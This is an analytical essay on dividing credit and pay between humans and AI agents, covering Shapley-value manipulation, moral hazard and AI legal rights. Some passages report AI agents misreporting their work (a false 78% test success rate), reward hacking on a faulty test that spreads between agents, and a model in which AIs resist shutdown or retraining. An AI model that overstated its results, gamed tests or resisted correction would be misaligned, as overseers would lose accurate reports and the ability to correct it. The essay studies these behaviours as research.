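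*CASI* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that search for information. It stores the results of each search and scores every combination of them without searching again. Five actions need 31 scorings, compared with six for leave-one-out. But stored results cannot show what an agent would have done next if an earlier search had found nothing. The median similarity between *CASI*'s credits and Shapley values from replays was 0.42, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

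### Work that happens only once

Nobody can repeat a discovery under the same conditions. Now that OpenAI has published its Navier–Stokes proof, any agent with web access can find it, and later models may learn it in training. The company could cut off web access and go back to the models it used in September, but its researchers would still know which approach had worked.

If a team succeeds in its only attempt, the 95% confidence interval for its chance of success runs from 2.5% to 100%. The value of the full team is therefore very uncertain, even before anyone estimates what a smaller team would have achieved.

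The parties could test the same agents on 100 easier problems, with and without a particular contributor. This would show what the contributor usually contributes to solving such problems, but the most important discoveries are often the least like other work. The parties could also rely on the record of the successful attempt, much as In-Run Data Shapley relies on a single training run. A fixed rule would then give the same shares every time, but the shares would not show how much of the success was due to luck. If ten companies had made the same attempt and only one had succeeded, the winner's record could look the same.

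## How the scores can be manipulated

A party can deliberately raise its own score without adding anything to the joint work. For example, it can pose as several contributors, which game theorists call false-name manipulation. Changing the formula does not necessarily prevent this. *Coalitional games in open anonymous environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) showed that the Shapley value, the core and the least core can all be manipulated when contributors are anonymous, as they often are on the internet.

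### Splitting one party into several

An indispensable party can increase its share by appearing as two parties. Suppose a result worth 1 needs data from both A and B, so each gets 1/2. If A splits its data between two names so that the result needs both parts as well as B's data, each of the three names gets 1/3, and A's total share rises to 2/3.

Burnat and Davidson use this example to prove that no payment rule can both pay every reported identity its Shapley value and guarantee that nobody gains by using more names. The first requirement fixes A's payment at 1/2 before the split and 2/3 after it, which violates the second. The conflict arises even in a very simple game, where an extra contributor never does harm and the result is worth either 1 or nothing, so it doesn't depend on an unusual value function. A rule can avoid the conflict only by paying something other than these Shapley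 values or by using information about who is behind the names.

If n parties are all indispensable and one of them enters under k names, its total payment grows by a factor of

nk / (n + k − 1).

With two parties, a party that uses two names instead of one raises its total payment by a third, and using three names raises it by half. With 100 parties, using two names nearly doubles the payment (a factor of 200/101), so a small party in a large group has the strongest temptation to add names.

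In the running example, the formula applies only to the surplus of 40. If M's developer lists M as several agents that are useless without one another, the developer gains 6.7 from the second name, 3.3 from the third and 2 from the fourth. With a fee of 3 per extra name, the developer would stop at three names. A fee limits splitting, but it has to grow with the value of the project, and honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

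The developer also decides how to split M. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) points out that the value function alone doesn't contain enough information to analyse false names. The function gives the 100 that H and M produce together, but not what H would produce with half of M. A developer that wants a higher score can split M into pieces that produce nothing without each other.

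### Entering copies

Now suppose that two rival makers offer interchangeable agents and H needs only one of them. Each maker can decide how many copies to enter:

| Copies entered | First maker | Rival maker | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| Two by the first maker, one by the rival | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Two each | 14 | 14 | 72 |

In each order, only the first agent to arrive adds anything, so it gets all the agents' credit. A maker with one of the two agents has the first to arrive in half the orders. If it enters a second copy, it has two of the three agents, and one of them arrives first in two thirds of the orders. The extra copy lowers the agents' combined share from 33.3 to 30, because the first agent more often arrives before H, when it adds only 20. But the maker's own share rises from 16.7 (half of 33.3) to 20 (two thirds of 30). If both makers enter two copies,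 each gets less than if both had entered one.

Without a rival, copying lowers the maker's total from 40 to 33.3, because M adds more when H is already there. Many contributors, including most training data, add less to a larger group. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues proved in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020) that in such cases a party's total Shapley value never falls when it enters a copy of itself, and can rise. In one of their examples, a party adds 3 on its own, an average of 2 when one other party is present, and 1 when two others are. Its share is 2, but the party and its copy together get 2.33, because the first of the two to join tends to join earlier than a single copy would, when there is more to add.

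Copying is a bigger problem with agents than with people, because a developer can start a second copy of an agent for little more than the cost of running it, while a programmer can't join a project twice. The number of agents is also a design choice. Anthropic's enzyme search used about 950 agents and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group about 10,000, but engineers could have organised either around fewer agents that each did more. Engineers often have good technical reasons to use many agents or to let one agent start others, so a high count is not evidence of manipulation, and a ban on multiple agents would rule out a lot of honest work.

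The Banzhaf value partly solves the problem. Han and colleagues proved that a party's total Banzhaf value stays the same when the party adds one copy, and found that it falls with further copies. In the example with two makers, the Banzhaf values are 70 for H and 20 for each maker. If the first maker enters a second copy, its total stays at 20, but its rival's value is halved to 10 and H's rises to 75.

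However, these values add up to 110 before the copying and 105 after it, while the client pays only 100. If the parties scale the values down to total 100, the copier's payment rises from 18.2 to 19.0. Scaling also removes the protection against splitting. When A appears under two names, the three Banzhaf values are 1/4 each, so A's total is still 1/2. If they are scaled to add up to 1, each becomes 1/3, and A again gets 2/3. Burnat and Davidson warn that scaled and unscaled Banzhaf values can give opposite results for this reason.

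The Banzhaf value does not stop people from copying someone else either. If a stranger adds a copy of M to the original team, M's Banzhaf value falls from 40 to 20 and the stranger gets the other 20. Under leave-one-out scoring, the stranger gets nothing, but M's score also falls to zero, because if either M or the copy is removed, the other still does the same work.

### Shell companies

Owners of training data usually supply many items at once, so it is natural to treat each owner's collection as one contributor. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that an owner can exploit this by dividing its collection among several companies, which they call a shell company attack.

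An owner can raise its share of the score by splitting its texts between companies. Suppose two owners each have two equally useful texts. A model scores 48 if it learns from one text, 72 from two, 84 from three and 90 from all four. Each owner's share is 45. If the second owner puts its texts into two separate companies, the first owner adds 72 when it arrives first, 36 in the middle and 18 at the end, so its share falls to the average, 42. The two companies get 48 between them, up from 45.

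Unlike A in the earlier example, the second owner has no indispensable pieces. It gains because the benefit of each additional text falls steeply at first and then levels off. Lee and colleagues proved that splitting pays on average whenever

U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0,

where U(s) is the average performance of a model trained on s items. They note that this pattern is common in machine learning.

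They also tested the attack on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, after training it further on 30 logo images from each of four brands. When they split Google's images into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's, both brands' shares rose substantially. Google and Sprite then received more than Vodafone even for images the model generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone".

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to calculate a Shapley value for each item and add up the values of the items each owner supplied. In the example, each text is worth 22.5, so the second owner gets 45 no matter how many companies it sets up. They proved that this is the only rule that satisfies group versions of Shapley's axioms and keeps an owner's value the same no matter how the others group their data.

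The remedy removes the incentive to split, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the share of a party that splits. If A's two halves count as separate items, A gets 2/3 even under one name. The rule also needs a fixed list of items, such as the photographs in a collection. An agent has no such list, because its developer could describe the same system as one item or as 20.

Adding up item values can also reward an owner for hiding an item. *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (2009) gives an example in which one party holds item a and another holds items b and c. Producing a result worth 1 requires a and either b or c. Items b and c are worth 1/6 each, so their owner gets 1/3. If the owner conceals c, b becomes indispensable and its value rises to 1/2. A developer with a backup agent could likewise gain by not mentioning it. *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta,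 Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) introduces a version of the Shapley value that resists this trick.

### Overstated data

A party can also cheat while others measure its contribution, even if it keeps one name and one collection of data. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies companies that train a shared model without showing one another their data. To calculate Shapley values, a central server has them retrain the model on many combinations of data blocks, but it can't verify that each company uses the blocks it should.

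A good result from a combination raises a company's score if the company's blocks make up a larger share of that combination than of the full data. Suppose that three companies have four blocks each and one of them is the attacker. When a combination contains two of the attacker's blocks and one of another company's, the attacker wants the model to do well, so it secretly uses all four of its blocks. When a combination contains one of its blocks and five of the others', it wants the model to do badly, so it corrupts its block. The companies trained the final model honestly beforehand, so its quality doesn't reveal the fraud.

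Zheng and colleagues ran 90 trials with three companies, one of them a randomly chosen attacker. The table shows the average increase in the attacker's score for three prediction tasks:

| Score | Apartment rents | Bank customers | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Banzhaf value | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

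The leave-one-out figures are so large partly because the honest scores were close to zero. Shapley values add up to a fixed total, so the other companies lost exactly what the attacker gained. On the diabetes task, the other companies' combined value fell below zero.

Truth-Shapley, the researchers' method, first calculates each company's share using only combinations of the companies' complete data collections. A company then always benefits when the combinations that include its data do well, so it has no reason to corrupt that data. It also has no reason to replace it with other data, as long as it believes its honest data produces the best model.

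But Truth-Shapley treats each company as one contributor, so owners can profit by creating shell companies. Zheng and colleagues' attack exploits the way Lee and colleagues' remedy adds up the values of separate items. The choice between the two methods depends on which kind of cheating the parties can prevent by other means. If a buyer holds all the data and does the retraining, the owners can't cheat during the tests, so adding up item values is safer. Truth-Shapley is safer if the companies keep their data but everyone knows who owns each company.

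A developer could cheat in a similar way when someone tests an agent. Suppose M's developer secretly uses a stronger model for the solo test, which raises v(M) from 20 to 40. M's Shapley value then rises from 40 to 50 and H's falls to 50, although the program they delivered together is the same. Truth-Shapley would not prevent this, because it assumes that no party can do better in a test by cheating.

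### Agents that misreport their own work

Agents also report on their own work, and these reports can be false even if nobody at the developer intends to deceive anyone. In *Vibe Coding*, Knobel and Radziwill (2025) examined three long sessions in which a product lead built software with Claude, using models from 2025. One project was a tool to detect deception by AI systems. Claude described it as ready for use and reported a success rate of 78%. When the product lead challenged this, Claude reported that 97 of the 135 tests had failed, a success rate of 28%.

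In another session, Claude built tables and monitoring views for a database it had never found. The product lead had given Claude the wrong name, so a human mistake caused part of the wasted work. But Claude kept adding to the system and reporting progress instead of saying that it had no data.

Knobel and Radziwill interpret these episodes as systematic deception. Three sessions with one person are weak evidence of how often this happens, and current models may behave differently. Claude's later explanation that it might have been designed to appear competent is not good evidence of its motives, since it came from the same model after the product lead had accused it of lying. The false figure of 78% matters more for measurement than the motive behind it.

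Such reports are a problem for methods that assign credit from a project's log. If an agent writes that it has checked a proof, a language model that analyses the log could credit it with the check even if the check never took place. Running the tests again would have exposed the false success rate, but not the correction factor of 0.27 in Nguyen's project, because that code did pass its tests.

A false report can benefit the human collaborator too. Suppose M's report makes a program worth 80 look worth 100. M's Shapley value rises from 30 to 40 and H's from 50 to 60, so H has little financial reason to check the report before the client pays. The client, or someone else who doesn't share in the proceeds, has to check it.

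### Recognising copies

Burnat and Davidson's own defence against false names, the quotient semivalue, works on groups of similar items instead of reported identities. It has four steps:

1. Compare the submitted items and link those that are nearly the same or come from the same source.
2. Treat each set of linked items as one contributor, and replace duplicates with a single representative.
3. Calculate the Shapley value, or a related value such as Banzhaf's, for each set.
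4. Divide each set's value among the parties that submitted its items.

They tested this in a simulated market with eight data providers, one of which cheated. The table shows the cheater's total payment as a multiple of its honest payment:

| Attack | Ordinary Shapley value | Items grouped by similarity | Items grouped by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
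| Slightly altered copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Data divided among three names | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

With grouping by similarity, copying slightly lowered the cheater's score. But grouping had no effect on the split in the last row, where the cheater divided its data without repeating any of it, so there was no similarity to detect.

The method also depends on how similar two items must be before it links them. If the threshold is too strict, the method misses altered copies, and if it is too loose, the method merges the work of independent providers, which can make cheating more profitable. For example, if the method wrongly merges the data of an honest provider and a cheater who uses three names, and divides the value equally among the names, the cheater gets three quarters of the value instead of half. In the simulated market, a loose threshold increased the gain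 from a clean split from 1.60 to 1.84. When the researchers added wrong links at a rate of 40%, the gain from copying reached 2.46. Dividing by the number of distinct items instead of names cut the effect of the wrong links by more than half.

The right threshold varies with the kind of data. On a scale where 1 means identical, thresholds of 0.90 and above prevented copying in a collection of photographs. With news articles, thresholds up to 0.90 worked, but at 0.95 and above the cheater's gain was 1.78, slightly more than the 1.72 it got with no defence. Burnat and Davidson offer a way to estimate a suitable range in advance, and it worked on a set of images they had not used to develop it.

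Mistakenly merging independent work could be a serious problem with agents. Two correct solutions to the same programming task often look alike, so a similarity test could treat two rival makers' agents as copies of each other even though neither maker had copied anything.

### Clean splits and verified identity

When a developer divides an agent into a planner, a coder and a tester, one writes a plan, another code and the third a list of errors. These outputs have so little in common that comparing them wouldn't show that they come from the same party. Burnat and Davidson conclude that detecting such splits requires other evidence, such as linked accounts, licences or identity checks. They mention an older argument by the computer scientist John Douceur that, without a trusted authority or some scarce resource, a distributed system can't stop people from creating multiple identities.

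The data alone also can't show whether two accounts with identical data belong to one cheater or to two honest owners. Identity checks can, but they require providers to give up some privacy.

Once the parties know who owns each contributor, they can group contributors by owner and use the Owen value. H's share then stays at 60 however many parts M's developer lists. In the market with two rival makers, each maker would get 16.7 however many copies it entered. Grouping by owner is probably the most reliable defence against false names, and it is more practical for agents than for anonymous data because a client usually has a contract with each developer it pays.

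A determined developer could still set up a legally separate company to own the tester, or give a partner firm part of the payment to supply it. An identity check would correctly show two owners. The parties would then have to decide whether to count the second firm separately, and honest firms also have similar arrangements.

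## What happens when pay depends on the score

Suppose H and M's developer agree on who counts as a contributor, nobody cheats, and the score is accurate. Paying by the score can still make their joint work worse, because people and companies change what they do when money depends on a number.

### Sharing out the whole product

Economists studied this problem in teams of people long before there were AI agents. Suppose two workers produce e₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are their efforts, and effort costs each of them e²/2 in time and trouble. Extra effort adds to output at a rate of 1 and to the worker's costs at a rate of e, so it is worthwhile until e reaches 1. The workers then produce 2 at a total cost of 1, leaving a surplus of 1.

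If they share the output equally, each keeps only half of what extra effort produces and stops at an effort of 0.5. Together they produce 1 at a total cost of 0.25, so the surplus falls to 0.75. With an 80–20 split, the efforts are 0.8 and 0.2, and the surplus falls further, to 0.66.

Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that if people can observe only the total output, and the workers share all of it, no rule for splitting it gives everyone a reason to put in the efficient effort. Border explains why in *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), a set of notes on the theorem. Suppose two workers each put in an effort of 1, and one considers cutting back to 0.9. This would spare that worker effort worth 0.095 and lower output by 0.1. Nobody could tell which worker had cut back, so to deter both, the rule would have to take at least 0.095 from each, or 0.19 in total. But the workers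 have only 0.1 less to share, so at least one of them would lose no more than 0.05 and would gain by cutting back.

An accurate individual score avoids this problem when the total output is the sum of the workers' separate outputs. Each worker's Shapley value then equals that worker's own output, and paying each worker according to that value brings both efforts back to 1.

Paying by Shapley value works less well for H and M, who produce a surplus of 40 together. Suppose H could spend 8 on learning to review M's code, which would raise their joint output from 100 to 110 but leave both solo outputs unchanged. The team would gain 2 overall, but H's Shapley value would rise by only 5, so H would lose 3. If H instead spent the 8 on becoming a better programmer generally, and both v(H) and the joint output rose by 10, H's Shapley value would rise by the full 10. Shapley payments therefore reward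 skills that H can use without M more than skills that are useful only in the team.

Measuring output in more detail can help. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that if output has enough separate dimensions, there is generally an efficient scheme that pays out exactly the total. Two parties who each make one kind of effort need at least three dimensions, such as speed, security and ease of maintenance.

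### Paying everyone the full difference

One solution is to pay each worker the full amount of any increase in output. Each receives the total output, e₁ + e₂, minus a fixed fee of 1, and so has a reason to raise effort to 1. When both do, each receives 2 − 1 = 1, and the payments add up to the output of 2.

The workers' total pay equals the output only when output is 2. If a good idea raises output to 2.5, the workers are due 3 in total, and an outsider has to supply the missing 0.5. If output falls to 1.5, they are due only 1, and the outsider keeps 0.5.

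*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) develops a scheme of this kind for a company whose managers might send false information to head office. Each manager receives the profit of their own unit plus head office's estimate of the other units' profits, minus a fixed charge. A manager who misleads head office to benefit their own unit then bears the resulting losses in the other units. Groves did not require the payments to add up to the company's profit, because they could be "success indicators" instead of money. A developer can use such indicators to train agents, but H and the developer want to divide money.

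The leave-one-out scores of 80 and 60 have the same effect. If H and the developer each pay a fixed fee of 20, their total pay falls from 140 to 100. If H then learned to review M's code, H and the developer would each receive the full 10 for that improvement, and the client would have to pay 120 for a program worth 110.

A bonus scheme needs no extra money. In Border's version, each worker receives a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. With bonuses of 0.9 each for an output of 2, each worker gains 0.4 by putting in an effort of 1, as long as the other does too. An outsider keeps the remaining 0.2. Social Science Space calls this outsider a "budget-breaker" and gives a venture capitalist as an example.

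The scheme has serious weaknesses. A worker who expects the other to do nothing does best by doing nothing too. The outsider also benefits if output falls just short of the target, since both workers then lose their bonuses. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* points out that such a harsh penalty doesn't work when the result depends partly on luck. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) adds that the solution generally fails for people who dislike risk. H might reasonably refuse a contract that pays nothing if a server fails on the last day.

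A contract can motivate everyone well without paying them their measured contributions. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2024) found in *Contracts for Teams Under Imperfect Observability* that the best contracts pay people for their own productivity and for complementing productive colleagues. These payments are meant to get the most out of the team, not to reward people fairly for what they have done.

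### A reward for dependence

A developer paid by M's leave-one-out score would earn more if H became less able to work alone. The same is true of M's Shapley value, ½ × [v(M) + v(H,M) − v(H)], because v(H) counts against it. Suppose v(H) falls from 40 to 20, while the team still produces 100:

| Score | H can produce 40 alone | H can produce 20 alone |
|---|---|---|
| M's Shapley value | 40 | 50 |
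| M's leave-one-out score | 60 | 80 |
| H's Shapley value | 60 | 50 |
| H's leave-one-out score | 80 | 80 |

This can happen even if H loses no skill. If M stores the design in a format that only M can read, or writes working code that nobody else can follow, H can do less alone from then on. A developer might cause this unintentionally by making its agent as convenient as possible.

Showing that people lose skills would require testing them without AI before and after a long period of using it, which was not the purpose of METR's trials.

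H has a similar reason to keep M dependent. Suppose H could write clear notes about the client's needs, which would raise v(M) from 20 to 40 and the joint output from 100 to 110. H's Shapley value would fall from 60 to 55, and H's leave-one-out score from 80 to 70, so H would score higher by keeping the knowledge private. Under either measure, H loses whenever H's help raises M's solo output more than the team's output.

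Young's monotonicity condition doesn't prevent this. It protects H's share only if none of H's marginal contributions falls, but what H adds to M's work falls from 80 to 70 once M has the notes.

The parties could fix v(H) at 40 when they sign the contract, so that the developer gains nothing if H later becomes less capable. But then H would lose part of the reward for improving. If H later learned to produce 80 alone and the team's output rose to 140, H would receive 80 and the developer 60, instead of the 100 and 40 they would receive if v(H) were updated. H would also have a reason to prepare unusually hard for the initial test.

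### Rewards that can be copied

The problem of outside money disappears if the parties receive something that can be copied freely, because one party's copy takes nothing away from the others. In *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025) consider organisations that combine their data to train a model. Each receives a version of the model as its reward, and those that contributed more receive better versions.

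Sim and colleagues had already proposed setting the quality of each version by ordinary Shapley values. Filter and colleagues use ratios instead. When contributor i joins coalition C, its relative contribution is

v(C ∪ {i}) / v(C) − 1,

or zero if C produces nothing. They average this over all orders of arrival to get φᵢ, and set the reward at

rᵢ = (φᵢ / φ_max)^ρ × v(everyone).

Here φ_max is the largest of the averages, and ρ is a number from 0 to 1. Everyone gets the best model when ρ = 0, and model quality is proportional to φᵢ when ρ = 1.

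In the running example, the formula gives H an average of ½ × (100/20 − 1) = 2 and M an average of ½ × (100/40 − 1) = 0.75. With ρ = 1, H would receive a version worth 100, and M's side would receive one worth 37.5.

Workers still have a reason to slack when their output can be copied for free. If the two workers each receive a full copy of what they produce, worth e₁ + e₂, each still stops at an effort of 1, for a total surplus of 3. But extra effort now benefits both of them, so the efficient effort is 2 each, which would give a surplus of 4, and they again achieve only three quarters of what is possible.

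The ratio rule also gives a larger reward for dependence than Sim and colleagues' rule does. If v(H) falls to 20, the reward of M's side rises from 37.5 to 100 under the ratio rule, and from 66.7 to 100 under Sim and colleagues' rule with the same ρ.

Filter and colleagues motivate their rule by comparing an improvement in accuracy from 10% to 20% with one from 90% to 92%. The ordinary Shapley value would reward the first more, since ten points is a bigger gain than two, although they say it would reward the second more. Their more useful result is that their rule and the Shapley value satisfy the same list of fairness and incentive conditions. Rewards of this kind therefore have no set of conditions that singles out one rule as decisively as the Shapley value is singled out when people divide money.

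### Whether a promised reward affects an agent

When a client pays for M's contribution, the money goes to the developer. The payment can influence M only indirectly, for example if someone mentions a reward in M's instructions or if the developer uses the score in training.

Promising money doesn't seem to make models more accurate, and it can't help much when a model is already performing as well as it can. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Some prompts promised payment for each correct answer, and some asked the model to behave like a human participant, but neither had a detectable effect.

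Stated rewards can matter more when a model has to choose between its own score and the team's. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turned Holmström's problem into a text game. An agent could collect 0.35 by answering its own question, or give that up and pay a fee to discover a danger facing another agent. With scripted partners, warning the other agent led to a team success worth 1, and the agent that helped received a stated share of it. At a fee of 0.10, helping earned the agent more than answering its own question only if its share was above 45%.

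GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, followed this calculation closely. It never helped when helping would have lowered its overall payoff by 0.05, and always helped when it would have gained 0.05. Anthropic's Fable 5 understood the payoffs just as well but helped in 97.9% of the cases where it stood to lose. But in a version where both agents made their own choices and looking for the danger carried a fee of 0.15, Fable 5 paid to look in only 5.6% of cases, and the team never succeeded.

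These agents received no money, so the results concern how models respond to a description of rewards. They suggest that an agent's instructions should not describe its share of the proceeds without a good reason. An agent that would otherwise warn its partner might not do so if it is told that it will receive only 20% of the benefit.

### Training on individual credit

Training has a more lasting effect because it changes the model, making highly rewarded actions more likely whether or not the model wants anything. If a developer trained M to maximise its Shapley value, training could favour actions that keep H dependent, even if nobody at the company had thought of them. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

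In Groves's model, even a tiny share of the profit is enough to motivate managers, because effort is no burden to them. Programs do not get tired either, but *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes "lazy agents" that contribute little and rely on others as a persistent problem. When the reward is shared, an agent that did nothing gets as much as one that did all the work, so training can reinforce doing nothing whenever the team succeeds.

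Giving agents individual credit often improves their joint results. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares a pair of agents' result with what it would have been without one of them. Training on this difference often improved the pair's mathematical reasoning, though the gains varied between models and sets of problems. SHARP, which adds individual credit to a shared reward, did slightly better than the best method with only a shared reward. In *COSAC* (2026), four small models answered science questions in turn, in a test of only ten questions. When the team's reward depended on agreeing on the right answer, individual credit raised the final reward to 0.91, versus 0.84 for a rival method. When it depended on each model's own answer, the rival did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

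Giving credit too narrowly can destroy cooperation. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes a kitchen simulation in which one chef has to supply the other. When both got credit for the completed step, they learned to work together. When only the chef who completed it got credit, the average score fell by about 65 points, to 0.4, because the supplier no longer had any reason to pass anything on. An employer who credits only the agent that submits the finished code could cause the same problem.

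Some researchers therefore mix the two kinds of reward. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* divides half of the reward equally and half by Shapley value, so H would get 55 and M 45. The equal half is meant to keep training stable when the estimates of individual credit are poor.

The mixture suits training better than payment. The algorithm's inventors state that in a convex game, the mixture always gives each group at least what it could earn alone. But in a convex game where H could produce 90 alone, M nothing and both together 100, the mixture would give H only 72.5, so H would earn more by working alone.

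Rewarding only the team's result can also teach agents a shortcut. Malenfant used a program to rewrite the instructions of Muse Spark 1.1, another language model, to raise its score in the warning game. The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the agents almost stopped looking for dangers. The new instructions relied on a pattern in this version of the game, where the option with the highest stated value was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5% and then to zero. A different method, which gave credit for the difference a warning made, produced agents that still looked for the danger when the pattern changed.

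### Leaderboards at work

People also respond to scores when no pay formally depends on them. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and it used internal leaderboards to track how many tokens employees' AI tools processed. According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, some employees had agents automate unnecessary tasks to increase their totals. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon said the figures would not count in performance reviews. But several employees believed that managers were watching the figures, and one spoke of "perverse incentives".

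This also happened at other companies. An employee at Meta created a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 colleagues and awarded titles such as "Token Legend", according to Fortune (2026). Gergely, in *The Pulse*, describes developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce who wasted tokens to meet targets for AI use. These reports rely on accounts from individual employees, so they don't show how common the practice was. Amazon responded by removing a leaderboard, and HR Brew reports that a senior vice president told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". An Amazon spokesperson said employees had built the leaderboard informally, according to *Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee ‘Tokenmaxxing’* (2026).

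Token counts measure how much AI people use, not what they achieve with it. Comparing the outcome with and without a task would give no credit for a pointless one, because removing it would change nothing. The leaderboards are therefore a good argument against paying for activity, but a weaker one against paying for measured contribution.

Paying for measured output can draw effort away from work the measure leaves out, even when the measure is good. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2016) gives the example of a manager who neglects a company's long-term health because the bonus depends on short-term cash flow. If H's pay depends on the value of finished programs, H has less reason to train a junior colleague or report a problem in someone else's project. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses a model of such competing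 tasks to explain why an employer may prefer a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist. A fixed wage for H and a fixed subscription for M would also remove the reward for making the other party dependent.

### Cheating that spreads

In November 2026, a set of experiments showed how an acceptance rule can affect a whole group of agents, even without pay or further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code specially for the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test. The 17 experiments covered about 20,000 agents, most running on the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna.

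When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, and their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The sentence about acceptance seems to explain most of the difference. Among agents who saw no one else's work, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included the sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

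Seeing an accepted cheat made agents much more likely to cheat. When the record showed one by a teammate, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Paying agents for passed tests would make this worse. The agents who reported the faulty test followed their instructions, but a value function that counts passed tests would give them no credit for it. The cheaters would get the credit, and others could learn from their accepted code how to earn it. The score might have been accurate when every agent worked alone and become inaccurate once they could see what the system accepted.

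The effect varied between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

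Cheating carried over to new work only in some conditions. When agents that had seen a cheat accepted moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, no agents cheated on the second problem.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted. A note that an audit had later overturned the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests.

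An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. An employer who refuses to pay for such work may therefore also have to hide it from the other agents, although Vaid has not yet tested whether that would stop the cheating from spreading.

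## What happens when legal rights depend on contribution

M receives nothing today, however high its score is. The law treats an AI system as the property of whoever made it, so M's developer collects what H pays. Some writers want the law to let AI systems own money and make contracts.

One possible justification for giving AI agents legal rights is that an agent deserves a return on its work, which requires measuring how much it did. Another is that people would be safer or richer if AI systems could own things and trade. Under the second justification, nobody would have to measure M's part, because M and H would agree on M's share of the 100.

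### The claim that an agent has earned its pay

The best argument that M has earned a wage compares M with a human worker. If a second programmer had done M's work, few would think it fair for everyone else to divide the 100 and leave that programmer with nothing. If the programmer deserves pay for the work, then M does too, because it did the same work and it shouldn't matter that M is a program.

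Ellerman's principle that the people responsible for a product should own it could give this argument a legal form. The principle would make M a joint owner of the program if an agent could be responsible for what it does, but Ellerman denies that it can.

It is harder to show that an AI agent deserves something for its work than to show that it did the work. A tractor also does work, but it doesn't deserve anything in return. Desert usually goes with responsibility, and Pennock, for one, denies that agents can bear moral responsibility. Someone who thinks M can't deserve blame for a bug has little reason to think it deserves payment for fixing one. It is also unclear whether a wage would benefit M.

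The objection that M owes its abilities to its developer is weaker, because people can deserve pay for using what parents and teachers taught them.

Even if M can deserve a wage, someone has to decide how much. M's contribution is 40 by the Shapley value and 60 when measured against having no agent. The long dispute over Clark's theory suggests that neither figure would settle what M deserves.

### Rights for the sake of human safety

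In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that sufficiently capable AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already can. They mean future systems that are roughly as capable as people, reason strategically and have some goals that people don't share. They defend these rights without deciding whether an AI deserves anything.

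Under current law, the owner of such a system may switch it off or retrain it. The system therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which an "attack" is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including a shutdown:

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
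| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000. Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect to lose everything.

A law against deleting AIs might help, but only if the payoffs are right. In one version, AIs that obey the law get 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and people keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could give AIs more than 1,000 and leave people with more than 3,000. People would also be tempted to repeal a right that requires them to give something up.

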